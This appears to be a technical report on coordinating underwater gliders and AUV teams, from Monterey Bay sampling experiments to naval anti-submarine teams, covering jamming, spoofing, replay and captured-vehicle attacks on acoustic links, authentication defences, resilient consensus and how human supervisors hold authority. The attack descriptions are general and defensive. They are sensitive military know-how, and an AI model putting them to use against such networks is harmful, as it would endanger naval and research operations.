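### Measuring where the map is most uncertain

In adaptive sampling, vehicles change their routes as information comes in, so that their measurements are more useful. One aim is to leave as little uncertainty as possible in a map of, say, water temperature. Leonard, Paley and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet in an Adaptive Ocean Sampling*, calculated this uncertainty by assuming that the correlation between conditions at two points is

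c = exp(−d/22 − t/2.2)

where d is the distance between them in kilometres and t is the time between them in days. A perfect measurement at one point leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the original variance at the other.

If a glider measured the temperature 5 km away half a day ago, c is 0.63 and 60% of the variance remains. A second glider at the same place and time would not have reduced it further, but one 5 km away on the opposite side at that time would have reduced it to 51%. Much of the data from gliders that bunch together is therefore redundant.

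The fleet's score is the negative logarithm of the remaining variance, averaged over the whole region. It depends on where and when the gliders measure, but not on what they find, so software can score a plan before any glider carries it out. For the same reason, the score includes no bonus for following an eddy that scientists want to study.

### Three gliders in formation, 2003

In August 2003, the second Autonomous Ocean Sampling Network experiment (AOSN-II) put more than a dozen gliders into Monterey Bay, California. *Multi-AUV Control and Adaptive Sampling in Monterey Bay* (Fiorelli, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) describes two trials in which three Slocum gliders had to travel in a triangular formation, and a third in which one Slocum followed a drifting buoy.

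The triangle formed around a virtual leader, a moving point that existed only in software. Imaginary springs linked the gliders to this point and to one another. The springs pushed gliders apart when they were too close, pulled them together when they were too far apart, and had no effect at very long distances. If the triangle became too distorted, the virtual leader slowed down.

The gliders could not communicate underwater. Every two hours, a computer ashore simulated the formation and turned each glider's simulated path into a list of waypoints. Each list had to be ready when its glider surfaced, so the planners used measurements of the ocean current from two dives earlier.

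The first trial lasted 16 hours. The gliders were meant to stay 3 km apart, but their spacing was off by 423 m on average, and the centre of their triangle was 623 m from its planned position. In the second trial, currents at times exceeded 0.3 m/s, close to the gliders' own speed of 0.4 m/s. The average spacing error was 7% when the planned spacing was 6 km and 22% after the planned spacing was reduced to 3 km. In both trials, the centre strayed farthest when the current differed most from the one used in the plan. Even so, the temperatures measured in the first trial correctly showed the direction of the coldest water.

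The buoy was hard to follow even though it averaged just 0.07 m/s. The glider received new waypoints only every two hours, and predictions of the buoy's path were generally not accurate for that long.

For the rest of the month, the gliders followed their tracks without coordination. Leonard's *Cooperative vehicle environmental monitoring* reports that strong currents pushed them into clumps, which made their data less useful. Preventing such clumping became a main aim of the next experiment.

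### Six gliders for 24 days, 2006

The Adaptive Sampling and Prediction experiment (ASAP) used ten gliders in an area of 22 by 40 km just northwest of Monterey Bay. Four Spray gliders patrolled the edges, and an experienced pilot adjusted the timing of their turns back. Six Slocum gliders mapped the interior under automatic control for 24 days, covering 3,270 km.

The Slocum gliders first followed three loops, with two gliders on opposite sides of each. Each glider steered according to the relative positions and headings of certain others, and there was no leader. A glider held back by a current cut inside the loop to catch up, while its partner swung wide to avoid overtaking it.

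This rule was decentralized in form, but a single computer at Princeton University applied it for every glider. The software, which Paley, Zhang and Leonard describe in *Cooperative Control for Ocean Sampling*, planned with a simple model of the gliders and predicted their motion with a detailed one. Each glider surfaced about every three hours, and whenever one did, the software predicted where and when the others would surface and prepared new waypoints for the whole fleet. About 80% of the predicted positions were within 1.6 km of the actual ones.

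The steering rule could correct for weak currents, but one in ten measured currents was faster than 0.32 m/s, the glider speed assumed in the software. In early August, a northward current strengthened until four of the five Slocums then under automatic control had almost stopped. The scientists reversed the direction of all five so they would travel with the current near the shore and against it in deeper water, where it seemed weaker. One pair regained its spacing, but the other did so only after the scientists briefly sent its two gliders in opposite directions. The fleet's score had its largest drop on 6 August, then recovered.

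The Sprays had a worse problem at the western corner of the area, where they could at best hold their position against the current. The ocean models had not predicted this current and did not reproduce it even after two gliders had measured it. The supervisors knew what was wrong, and the whole team discussed what to do, but they found no solution until the current weakened.

### What the supervisors changed

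The scientists followed ASAP from their home institutions through a website that showed the gliders' positions, planned routes and score, with panels for discussion and voting. To change the pattern, an operator paused the software, replaced one file and restarted it. The scientists could first simulate a new pattern in forecast currents. Before the last change, they worried that one glider would be swept out of the area. Two forecasts suggested it would not, and it stayed on its route.

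They used 14 patterns, which means 13 changes, although Leonard and colleagues write in their conclusion that the pattern changed 14 times. Some changes had more than one reason, but their account supports roughly this division:

| Main reason | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders joining the fleet or breaking down | 5 | Moving a glider to another loop to replace one with a leak |
| Currents or poor spacing | 5 | Reversing all the gliders |
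| A new scientific aim | 3 | Moving a loop offshore to follow an eddy |

The supervisors therefore changed the pattern every 1.8 days on average. A lap of one of the original loops took about two and a half days, so most patterns ended before a glider could complete a lap. Only about three of the changes gave the fleet a new aim. The others adjusted the pattern to the gliders available or dealt with currents that the steering rule could not handle.

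A glider surfaced about 15 times between pattern changes, which gave the supervisors plenty of evidence about how each pattern was working. In the example team of four AUVs, the gateway would need half an hour to decode 15 reports from one vehicle. The vehicles in Tiranti and colleagues' submarine-tracking simulations chose a new plan every 130 seconds, or about 14 times in half an hour.

The count of 13 leaves out the pilot's adjustments to the Sprays and the decision on 21 August to end automatic control because all the Slocums might be prone to leaks. It also cannot include changes that the supervisors would have made if they had understood the situation better. Leonard writes that they may have missed opportunities because they found it hard to judge risks and balance competing aims, and that the gliders could not give them direct feedback.

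### AUVs that follow a moving water mass

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) has coordinated propeller-driven AUVs, one of which stayed submerged for days. *A system of coordinated autonomous robots for Lagrangian studies of microbes* (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) describes a deployment in an eddy north of Hawaii in March and April 2018. Aku, an AUV, drifted with a layer of microscopic algae about 100 m down and collected water samples. Opah, a second AUV, spiralled up and down nearby to measure the surrounding water. Mola, a Wave Glider, followed at the surface as a gateway.

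To stay in the layer, Aku dived to 260 m, recorded the temperature at the depth with the most chlorophyll, then returned to water at that temperature and followed it. The layer could move 36 m up or down in four hours, but Aku stayed within 0.15°C of its target temperature 98% of the time.

Opah and Mola used acoustic signals to measure Aku's direction and distance. Mola also received Aku's status reports acoustically and relayed them by satellite, so scientists aboard a research ship could follow its track in real time and intervene if necessary. Opah surfaced every few hours to send its measurements instead of sending them acoustically. The two AUVs did not share their findings with each other; Zhang and colleagues list such sharing as a future development. The deployment is good evidence that one AUV can follow another and that people can monitor both, but it did not test joint decisions.

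For the first day and a half, Opah could not track Aku steadily, and the two were relatively far apart. At one point, Opah's measurements suggested that Aku had left the layer, but Aku's own temperature readings showed that it had not. A supervisor who relied on Opah's measurements might have redirected Aku when it was already in the right place.

MBARI has since used larger teams. During a toxic algal bloom in Monterey Bay, three AUVs mapped the bloom and two others used the mapping data to decide where to collect samples, according to NCCOS's *‘Team’ of Uncrewed Vehicles Reveals Extent, Toxicity of Harmful Algal Bloom*. (NCCOS is a US government centre for coastal science.)

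### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

Glider operations are now much larger. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's *Hurricane Glider Coordination* (2026) reports 79 missions in the 2025 hurricane season, totaling 3,932 days at sea, or about 50 days per mission. The US Navy flew some of them. The Alaska Ocean Observing System's *UAF Glider Team Achieves Major Milestone with “Glide 365”* (2025) reports that a university team rotated six gliders to keep one at sea in the Gulf of Alaska for 441 consecutive days. These figures are evidence of endurance, but they don't show that the gliders coordinated automatically.

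As fleets grow, pilots cannot attend to every surfacing. Darvariu and colleagues tested software that does this work for them in two North Sea deployments totalling about three months and 1,000 km. Each time a glider surfaces, the software simulates many possible series of dives under uncertain currents and chooses the heading with the lowest expected travel time. In one deployment, this shortened the gliders' paths by 9.55% compared with steering straight for the goal. The software plans each glider's route separately, so it could complement a system like ASAP's but does not replace it.

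The closest military counterpart took place in September 2025 during a joint NATO exercise off Portugal. Eleven gliders with directional hydrophones formed an anti-submarine barrier and located an AUV serving as the target, according to JASCO's *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations*. JASCO, one of the companies involved, reports detections in "near-real-time" but gives no figures for delay, accuracy or false alarms. It also does not explain how the gliders were controlled or how often anyone intervened.

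### What applies to naval teams

In ASAP, a group of scientists supervised six Slocum gliders for 24 days with a change every other day. Only some of this experience would carry over to a naval officer supervising a team of AUVs. Gliders have the endurance for a barrier, where slow vehicles can wait for a submarine to come to them. But two of the six Slocums leaked and a third lost the use of its rudder, and a navy might have to recover or replace such vehicles near an adversary.

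ASAP's way of coping with intermittent contact would also work for AUVs. Its software planned waypoints for the next six hours, about twice the usual time between surfacings, so a glider that missed one update still had somewhere useful to go. The methods for dealing with currents apply to AUVs too, though faster vehicles need them less. A current of 0.3 m/s can stop a glider but slows an AUV travelling at 1.5 m/s by only a fifth. However, the gliders estimated currents from GPS fixes, so an AUV that stays submerged needs another way to measure them.

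ASAP's central planning limits how far it can be compared with a decentralized AUV team. One computer applied the steering rule for every glider, so ASAP did not test what happens when vehicles have different information about one another. Its supervisors could also see each new plan before the gliders received it, whereas in a decentralized team the vehicles have the plan first and the supervisor may never receive it.

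The gliders surfaced every three hours, giving their supervisors a position fix, a full report and a chance to send new instructions. A naval team that stays submerged to avoid detection must rely on its acoustic links.

The gliders also had no adversary. Currents were hard to predict, but they did not respond to the fleet. A submarine's crew may be trying to escape, and they could learn the timing of a patrol that repeats the same loops. A submarine at 5 m/s is also about 70 times as fast as the buoy that the glider struggled to follow in 2003.

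Finally, the delay in Monterey Bay only made the map less accurate. When the current stopped most of the Slocums, the scientists could let the spacing deteriorate for more than half a day before they reversed the fleet. A submarine could pass through a broken barrier in that time. A naval supervisor would probably want to intervene much more often than every 1.8 days, and would have less information each time.

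## Spoofing and jamming of the team's links

Nobody tried to interfere with the gliders' messages in Monterey Bay. A naval team may face an adversary who does, and any acoustic modem within range can listen to the team or transmit to it. Jamming blocks messages with noise. Spoofing misleads a receiver about who sent a message, when, or from where. The main attacks do different kinds of damage:

| Attack | What the adversary does | What goes wrong |
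|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out messages with noise | Tracks and task lists go out of date, and a recall order may not arrive |
| Replay | Records a genuine message and sends it again later | A vehicle may follow an old track, repeat a task or obey an order that the supervisor has withdrawn |
| Forged message | Sends a new message in a member's name | A false contact enters the map, a false track or bid diverts vehicles, or a false recall ends the mission |
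| False range | Makes a signal arrive at a misleading time | The receiver's position estimate shifts, and so does everything it adds to the map |
| Captured vehicle | Takes over a member, including its secret keys | Any of the above, in messages that seem to come from a trusted teammate |

### Incidents, experiments and conjecture

In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew in a small boat captured a US Navy glider on the surface of the South China Sea as an American ship was preparing to recover it. The crew had no need to attack the glider's communications. China returned the glider five days later.

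Jamming above the water can also distort satellite navigation and interrupt radio and satellite links, according to Seapower's *NATO’s Biggest Naval Exercise Proves Undetectable Ship-to-Ship Laser Communication*. This could cut an AUV team's gateway off from the supervisor or spoil the GPS fix that a vehicle has surfaced to get. The NATO exercise tested laser links between Portuguese Navy ships as an alternative to radio.

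Published evidence about attacks on the acoustic links comes mainly from experiments. Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues recorded signals at a naval exercise off Portugal in September 2021 to test spoofing attacks on them later (*Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications*, 2022). *Authentication of Underwater Assets* (Téglásy, Wengle and colleagues, 2022) calls it "easily imaginable" that an adversary could capture an AUV by sending it false commands, but this is conjecture. Navies have good reasons to keep real attacks secret, so it would be hard to judge from public records how common they are.

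### Telling jamming from ordinary loss

*A Cross-Layer, P+S Approach in Underwater Communication* (2024) lists jammers, echoes and interference as the main causes of underwater packet loss. Whatever the cause, the receiver is left with a packet it can't decode.

Suppose a jammer raises the example team's packet loss from 50 to 75%. Over ten minutes, the four AUVs send 40 packets, and the gateway decodes about ten instead of 20. If losses were independent, the gateway would decode ten or fewer without jamming in about one of every 900 ten-minute periods, so an alarm that triggers at ten or fewer would seem reliable.

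Losses vary too much in real conditions for this alarm to be reliable. Caiti, Calabrò and colleagues (2013), in *Mobile Underwater Sensor Networks for Protection and Security*, measured average losses from one fixed node of 55% on one day and 68% on the next at a 2011 trial in Norway, with no adversary. At 68% loss, the alarm would go off in about a quarter of all ten-minute periods. Making it less sensitive would let a moderate jammer go unnoticed.

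Measuring the background noise helps a little. If packets disappear while the water is quiet, the cause is probably echoes or fading. If the noise has risen, the supervisor can check whether a ship is passing. But an adversary may be aboard that ship, and the vehicle's noise measurements have to get through the jamming to reach the supervisor.

### Who decides when the team is on its own

An adversary who can block messages can choose when the team falls back on its rules for lost contact, without forging a message or stealing a key. If the vehicles continue by default, jamming can keep a plan in force after the supervisor has withdrawn it. If they surface when their permission runs out, jamming brings them up, perhaps within sight of the adversary.

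If vehicles that lose contact keep surveying but do not carry out irreversible tasks, jamming can delay those tasks but not trigger them. A supervisor who approves this rule should assume that an adversary will choose when it applies by jamming the link.

Jamming can also cut off the supervisor alone. Noise near the gateway may block the vehicles' reports while the vehicles, farther away, still hear each other. They keep changing their plans and cannot tell that the supervisor has stopped receiving their reports unless the gateway regularly confirms what it has decoded.

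### Authentication tags and what they cost

A message authentication tag lets a receiver check that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The sender calculates the tag, a short code, from the message and the key, and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs. A checksum also reveals changes, but anyone can calculate one, so it protects only against accidental errors.

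Shorter tags leave more room for data but are easier to guess. An adversary sending forged 64-byte packets nonstop at 100 bits per second could try about 5,600 guessed tags in eight hours.

| Tag length | Share of a 64-byte packet | Chance that at least one forgery passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 1.6% | Almost certain |
| 2 bytes | 3% | 8% |
| 4 bytes | 6% | About 1 in 760,000 |
| 16 bytes | 25% | Practically zero |

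A four-byte tag would be too short on land, where an attacker can make far more attempts. Hamilton and colleagues put the recommended minimum there at over 96 bits (12 bytes), but they consider 32 or 64 bits usable under water because the slow channel limits the number of messages. In the example team, a 28-byte status message, a four-byte tag and a two-byte counter leave 30 bytes, exactly enough for one track. A 16-byte tag would leave too little room for the track.

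Encryption hides a message's contents, but it does not replace the authentication tag. Caiti and colleagues warn that an adversary can flip bits in an encrypted message to cause predictable changes in the decrypted text, which the receiver cannot detect without authentication.

Tags also give the supervisor better evidence of an attack than packet loss does. Noise usually makes a packet fail its checksum, so if several packets pass the checksum but fail the tag check, either someone is forging messages or a team member has the wrong key.

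### Old messages with valid tags

A replayed message passes the tag check because it is a copy of a real message. The usual defence is to number the messages. Each receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted from each sender and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. Gaps in the numbering don't matter, so the method tolerates packet loss.

Hamilton and colleagues added two bytes to each message in their sea experiments, using four bits to identify the sender and 12 for a counter. These were meant to ensure that no two messages used the same encryption settings, but receivers could also use the counter to reject replayed messages. The counter allows 4,096 messages per sender, enough for 68 hours at one message a minute.

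A counter alone does not stop a vehicle from accepting a replayed order that it missed the first time. Suppose the gateway sends permission to inspect a contact as order 41 and withdraws it as order 42, and vehicle C misses both. If an adversary later replays order 41, C accepts the order because it has never seen that number. An expiry time in the order would prevent this.

In Téglásy and colleagues' protocol, each packet carries an encrypted 29-bit timestamp that is accurate to a millisecond and covers six days. The receiver answers only if the timestamp is within set bounds and the sender has not already used it with the current key. The vehicles therefore need reasonably accurate clocks, which they may already have for ranging.

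### What JANUS includes

According to Hamilton and colleagues, NATO's JANUS standard originally had no built-in security. Its basic packet has 64 bits, including 34 for the user's data and eight for a checksum. AES, the most widely used encryption method, works on 128-bit blocks, so the user would have to pad the 34 bits of data with 94 more.

Researchers have added security in several ways:

- **Longer messages.** A JANUS packet can reserve time for extra data, called cargo. Hamilton and colleagues encrypted cargo at sea with a form of AES that needs no padding, and attached a four-byte tag.
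- **Very short messages.** Venilia, a British design, encrypts one of 256 agreed messages inside the basic packet, together with the addresses and a five-bit checksum. A random forgery would pass that checksum once in 32 attempts, though it would also need to contain valid addresses. *Underwater Confidential Communications* (2022) notes that the original papers gave neither a security analysis of the cipher nor a way to distribute keys.
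- **Full authentication of both parties.** Petrović, Téglásy and Katsikas (2022), in *Authenticated Encryption for Janus-Based Acoustic Underwater Communication*, add four-byte tags to the timestamp protocol in two alternative ways. They tested both only in simulation.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory developed Phorcys, a separate set of protocols, with support from Australian government scientists, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Phorcys uses the key to shape the sound as well as to encrypt the data, so the signal looks like noise to a listener without the key. This makes the team harder to detect, and an adversary who can't detect a packet can't easily time a jamming signal to coincide with it. Phorcys runs on commercial hardware, and Popoto Modem's *About Phorcys* explains how to send Phorcys messages with the company's modems.

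CMRE's *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* reports that NATO released a new version of the JANUS standard in 2024, but mentions no security features in that version. In 2025, CMRE began leading a support team to promote common standards for underwater communication.

### Keys on vehicles that someone can steal

Operators normally load the team's keys before the dive. The simplest arrangement is one key shared by the whole team, as in Hamilton and colleagues' sea experiments. However, anyone who extracts it from a captured vehicle can read every message and forge messages from any member, including the gateway. A new vehicle can't join during the mission unless it already has the key.

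Separate keys for each pair of members would limit the damage, but a broadcast would then need a tag for each receiver. For four receivers, four-byte tags would take up 16 bytes, or 25% of the packet. A digital signature would let every receiver check a message without being able to forge one, but a common type is 64 bytes long and would fill the packet.

The supervisor's most important orders, such as a recall, could have their own protection. Each vehicle could store a cryptographic hash of a secret 16-byte recall code, which would let it recognize the code when the gateway revealed it but not work it out beforehand. An attacker who captured one vehicle would then be unable to use it to recall the others.

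Two vehicles can also create a shared key by measuring how sound travels through the water between them. Each transmits a known signal and measures features of the signal it receives, such as its travel time. They convert the measurements into bits, correct the differences, and process the result into a key. An eavesdropper elsewhere should get different measurements. Hamilton and colleagues list how fast this method produces keys and how hard they are to break as open questions. CMRE is studying keys sent as single photons, and in 2025 it measured at sea how waves affect the light's polarization. The vehicles would have to come close together to use this method because light has a short range under water.

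*Secure and Efficient Authentication Protocol for Underwater Wireless Sensor Network Environments* (2026) instead relies on circuits whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. The circuits make it harder to copy a vehicle's identity onto another device, but they don't help if the adversary keeps the original vehicle running.

### Checking where a signal came from

A receiver can also check whether a signal arrived as it would have from the claimed sender. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) develops this idea for moving vehicles. The check adds no bytes to the message because it uses the received sound itself.

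Suppose vehicle A estimates that vehicle B is 1,000 m away, with a standard deviation of 50 m. A message in B's name arrives 1.6 seconds after its stated transmission time, so it appears to have travelled 2,400 m, and A rejects it. This check also catches most replays, because even a one-second delay adds 1,500 m to the apparent distance.

Checking measured distances against predicted ones is weaker against small errors in range. In the earlier navigation example, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 11 m. If the vehicle accepts anything within three standard deviations, a false range could be wrong by 33 m and move the position estimate by 27 m. An authentication tag would not reveal this, because it covers the message's contents and not its travel time. Limiting the size of each correction reduces the damage but also slows recovery from a real error.

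Receivers can also compare the pattern of echoes, which depends on where both vehicles are. Casari et al. (2023) report field experiments that suggest such features can be used for authentication. Téglásy and colleagues object that this does not protect against a modem placed right beside a trusted member of the team. The check can also reject a legitimate vehicle that has changed course since its last report.

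### UAN11 in Norway

UAN11, a trial described by Caiti and colleagues, is the best-documented early test of these defences at sea. It took place in the Trondheim fjord in May 2011, as the final test of a European project to protect ports and offshore installations. Over five days, the network included up to four fixed nodes, two AUVs and a research ship. A cable connected one fixed node, the base station, to a command centre ashore.

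The system encrypted messages without making them longer, then added a four-byte tag to each so that receivers could detect forgeries. Caiti and colleagues calculated that an adversary sending forgeries nonstop at 500 bits per second would need about 25 years, on average, to get one accepted. Vehicles were programmed to alert the command centre if too many messages failed the tag check.

The researchers switched security on during the afternoon of 26 May but deliberately left it off on one fixed node. The central database treated that node as an intruder and discarded all its packets until the team switched it to secure mode the next day. That afternoon, the node reported a simulated intrusion. If security had still been off on the node, the database would have discarded this legitimate report and it would not have reached the command centre.

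The delivery rate fell by 8% after security was turned on. Longer messages and worsening acoustic conditions both contributed, and the researchers could not separate their effects. The drop was small compared with ordinary day-to-day changes.

After the intrusion alarm, the command centre sent an AUV to investigate. On arrival it had no acoustic contact, so its software planned a route back toward the base station, where the operators regained control. This was sensible for a lost vehicle, but if a real intruder had been jamming the link, the same rule would have taken the AUV away from the place it was sent to inspect.

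UAN11 showed that authentication can work on a slow, unreliable network. The trial report describes no attack by an outside party, so the 25-year figure is still only a calculation.

### Sea tests in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Australia, Britain, the United States and Japan used acoustic messages to give tasks to an uncrewed underwater vehicle during Exercise Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025) dates the test to 16 and 17 July. Neither announcement reports security results.

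In the November 2025 depth trial by Cosimo and colleagues, the operator used a buoy's modem to listen to the AUVs and start the procedure. Without encryption and authentication, an outsider with a compatible modem could in principle do the same.

*A Collaborative System for Reputation-Based Security in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Francescon, Campagnaro and Zorzi, 2026) tests security more directly, using a reputation system in which members rate one another's behaviour and stop relying on those with low ratings. The researchers simulated attacks on the reputation system itself, including false accusations against honest members, and then validated the system in a dedicated sea trial. Such a system has to tolerate some failures to pass on messages, because a member with a poor link can look much like one that refuses to pass them on.

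### Ignoring extreme values

A captured vehicle has valid keys, a correct counter and perhaps a plausible position. Its teammates can still compare what it reports with what the others report. Resilient consensus does this by adding a step to ordinary consensus, in which vehicles repeatedly average their values. In the version by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, the designer chooses F, the number of hostile members to tolerate. Each vehicle then repeats these steps:

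1. It collects its teammates' values.
2. Of the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values lower than its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose A, B and C propose search depths of 10, 12 and 14 m, and a captured vehicle, D, proposes 100 m. With F set to 1, each honest vehicle discards D's value. B and C also discard A's, because it is the lowest they receive. With equal weights, A moves to 12 m and both B and C move to 13 m. Plain averaging would have moved all three to 34 m.

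The honest vehicles' values always stay between their own lowest and highest starting values, so approving a range of depths in advance still works if one vehicle is hostile. But that vehicle can pull the result toward either end by proposing a believable depth.

Agreement also depends on who can hear whom. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition for a fixed network with at most F hostile members, each sending the same value to all its neighbours. The network must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of vehicles, at least one of the following is true:

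- Every vehicle in one of the groups hears at least F + 1 vehicles outside its own group.
- At least F + 1 vehicles, counted across both groups, each hear that many outside their own group.

Even if every link works, tolerating F hostile members requires at least 2F + 1 vehicles. The example team of four can therefore tolerate one hostile member but not two, which would take five vehicles.

The four AUVs still meet the condition for F = 1 if one pair loses its two-way link, but not if two pairs do. Suppose A and B can't hear each other, and neither can C and D. A and C propose 10 m, while B and D propose 20 m. Each vehicle hears one teammate that agrees with it and one that doesn't, and it discards the value from the one that doesn't. The team therefore never agrees, even though all four vehicles are honest.

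*Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) points out that a team with unreliable links can only calculate the probability of meeting the condition. The four AUVs have 12 one-way links among them. The condition holds in about 2% of one-minute cycles if each link fails half the time, and in 53% if each fails 20% of the time. The vehicles could fill the gaps with older values, but they would take longer to agree. After UAN11, Caiti and colleagues judged that delay and packet loss made consensus methods impractical on their network even without this extra demand.

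Relaying values through other vehicles can make up for missing links, but it gives a hostile member more influence. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) notes that such a member can falsify the values it relays as well as its own. The paper's modified consensus rule accounts for the route each value has travelled. Tags made with a key that the relay does not hold would also expose any changes to the values it passes on.

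Discarding extreme values works for quantities that every vehicle can estimate, such as depth or current. It works much less well for tracks and tasks, because an uncompromised vehicle may detect something that the others cannot. If only B is close enough to hear a submarine, its report stands out just as a false report from a captured vehicle would. The team could lose the submarine by ignoring B, or be drawn away by acting on a false report. Sending one more vehicle to listen would limit the harm from either mistake, and a supervisor who received B's bearings could see that the track still depended on B alone.

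## Who holds authority: leaders, peers and human approval

A supervisor who sees that a track depends on one vehicle still needs the authority to overrule the team and a link that delivers the order in time. Teams differ in who may set goals, reassign tasks, change the search area and order a stop. The table shows who usually does so in four command structures, though real systems often mix them.

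| Structure | Sets goals | Reassigns tasks | Changes the search area | Orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator commands each vehicle | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| A leader vehicle commands followers | Operator, usually before the dive | Leader | Leader, within the operator's limits | Operator or leader |
| Peers decide by rule | Operator, before the dive | Any vehicle, by following the rule | Any vehicle, within the operator's limits | Operator, for vehicles that hear the order |
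| A hierarchy works through a gateway | Command centre | The team, unless the centre overrules it | Command centre | Command centre, or a local supervisor |

In all four, a vehicle can normally also stop itself, for example when it detects a leak.

### One operator and one beacon

Operators have usually coordinated AUVs by programming each one over radio at the surface. Rypkema, Schmidt and Fischell (2021) point out in *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* that this becomes impractical with large numbers. In their system, a single acoustic beacon directs the whole group. At the start of every second, the beacon plays whichever of four sounds the operator has selected, and each vehicle carries out the corresponding behaviour. The vehicles carry atomic clocks and small arrays of receivers, so the same sound also gives them their distance and direction from the beacon.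 The vehicles exchange no messages because each one's behaviour already accounts for its place in the group.

Rypkema and colleagues tested the system with three small AUVs in six deployments over three days in a river. A choice of four sounds conveys two bits, too few to specify a new waypoint. But the beacon repeats the order every second. Even if a vehicle missed half the sounds, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand, so a new order would normally take effect within seconds.

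The vehicles navigate relative to the beacon, so the operator moves the search area by moving the beacon. If the beacon drifts 100 m, the search area shifts 100 m too.

The vehicles send nothing back, so the operator can redirect the team quickly but gets no acoustic confirmation that it has obeyed and no report of what it has found. Rypkema and colleagues describe another group's fleet of four seismic-survey AUVs that avoided this problem with two modems on each vehicle. One modem was for navigation, and the other was for data, monitoring and the operator's commands.

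### A leader that only asks questions

The Utah fleet has nearly the opposite balance. Its operator receives regular reports but can only order an abort. The leader, a modified BlueROV (a small underwater robot), controls when each of the two AUVs transmits by polling them, but Durrant and colleagues don't describe it assigning tasks. The AUVs get their waypoints from files, so the people who prepared the files set the goals.

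The AUVs are also slightly buoyant, so one that loses power or control stops and floats to the surface without needing a message.

If the leader failed, the AUVs would receive no more requests and would stop transmitting. A display that relied on their replies would show three silent vehicles, even though two might be working normally. The operator could still send the abort order, because it comes from a separate fixed beacon. Losing a leader that assigned tasks would be more disruptive, because its followers would need either a new leader or a rule for carrying on alone.

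### Two leaders or none

Suppose A leads the example team of four, and B takes over if it receives nothing from A for a set time. B misses half of A's broadcasts, so it will sometimes take over while A is still working. The table assumes an eight-hour mission in which A broadcasts once a minute and each loss is independent of the others.

| Silence before B takes over | Mistaken takeovers | Time without a leader if A really fails |
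|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 7 per mission | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | In about 1 mission in 5 | 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | In about 1 mission in 140 | 15 minutes |

After a mistaken takeover, the team has two leaders, A and B. A may send vehicle C to the west area while B sends it to the east. One remedy is to number each change of leader and have every vehicle obey the leader with the highest number it has heard. A then steps down when it hears B's number, but until then, vehicles that have heard only A continue to follow it.

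Numbering does not help while the team is split into two pairs, because each pair can have its own leader. Requiring a leader to have majority support prevents this, but then neither pair has a leader.

Synchronized clocks allow a simpler rule. Before the dive, operators could load a schedule in which A leads until 10:00, B until 11:00, and so on. The team would never have two leaders, even if no message got through. But if A sank at 9:10, the team would have no leader until 10:00. The schedule therefore suits tasks in which conflicting orders do more harm than waiting.

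Having two leaders does no harm if the followers have a rule for combining what they receive. Rypkema and colleagues describe a 2012 test in Lisbon in which two leader AUVs sent their headings to a third, which stayed between them. This kind of compromise isn't possible when leaders disagree about an all-or-nothing action, such as releasing a load.

A team of peers does not risk losing a leader, but human authority can be divided whether or not a team has one. If two ships can send orders into the network, a vehicle may receive contradictory orders from two legitimate supervisors. It then needs a rule, loaded in advance, that specifies which supervisor has authority over which task.

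### NATO's underwater network

That problem grows when the ships and vehicles belong to different countries. NATO's Allied Underwater Battlespace Mission Network is meant to let them work as one force. *AUWB-MN* (Willett, 2026) describes it as a command-and-control architecture that will connect crewed and uncrewed vessels for tasks such as anti-submarine warfare and protecting seabed infrastructure.

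A consortium led by the Swedish company Saab finished the first phase of MANGROVE in autumn 2026. *MANGROVE Completes Phase 1 of NATO Underwater Network Plan* (Tringham, 2026) reports that the consortium gave NATO a report of more than 600 pages and a software model at the end of September, and that the project's 12 sponsor countries are reviewing them. The work mostly brought together existing NATO standards and created no new ones. David Burton, who directs the wider NATO initiative behind the project, told reporters on 16 November that the architecture "doesn't stipulate solutions", so each country can buy its own equipment as long as it fits the architecture.

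This flexibility is useful for procurement, but common message formats don't determine who is in charge. A British vehicle might be able to read an Italian ship's order but have no rule on whether to obey it. If vehicles from several countries divide tasks by auction, someone also has to decide whether one country's vehicle may assign work to another's, and who can stop it afterwards. MarineLink's *MANGROVE Consortium Completes Phase 1 of Allied Underwater Battlespace Mission Network* (2026) mentions "governance foundations" among the first phase's results, but neither it nor the other press accounts explain how the architecture divides authority.

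The next phase will develop a test environment where manufacturers can connect a new sensor or vehicle to check whether it meets the standards. The same facility could test whether a vehicle rejects an expired order, or an order from a ship that has no authority to command it.

The consortium intends to test the architecture at sea for the first time in July 2027, during at least part of NATO's Task Force X Arctic exercise in the High North. Willett lists preparatory events off Norway and an anti-submarine exercise in May. Tringham reports that the consortium was still working out the commercial arrangements in November. A useful trial would include a disputed order and a lost gateway, as well as successful data exchanges.

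### What silence permits

A supervisor can approve a single action, approve a class of actions in advance, or hold a veto. These arrangements may feel much the same on a good link, but on an acoustic link they differ mainly in what a vehicle does when it receives no message.

| Form of control | Example | If no message gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | B asks to inspect contact 7 and waits for a yes | B doesn't inspect it |
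| Approving a class of actions | Any vehicle may inspect mine-like objects in a marked area until 14:00 | Vehicles inspect until 14:00 |
| Veto | B announces that it will inspect contact 7 unless told not to | B inspects it |

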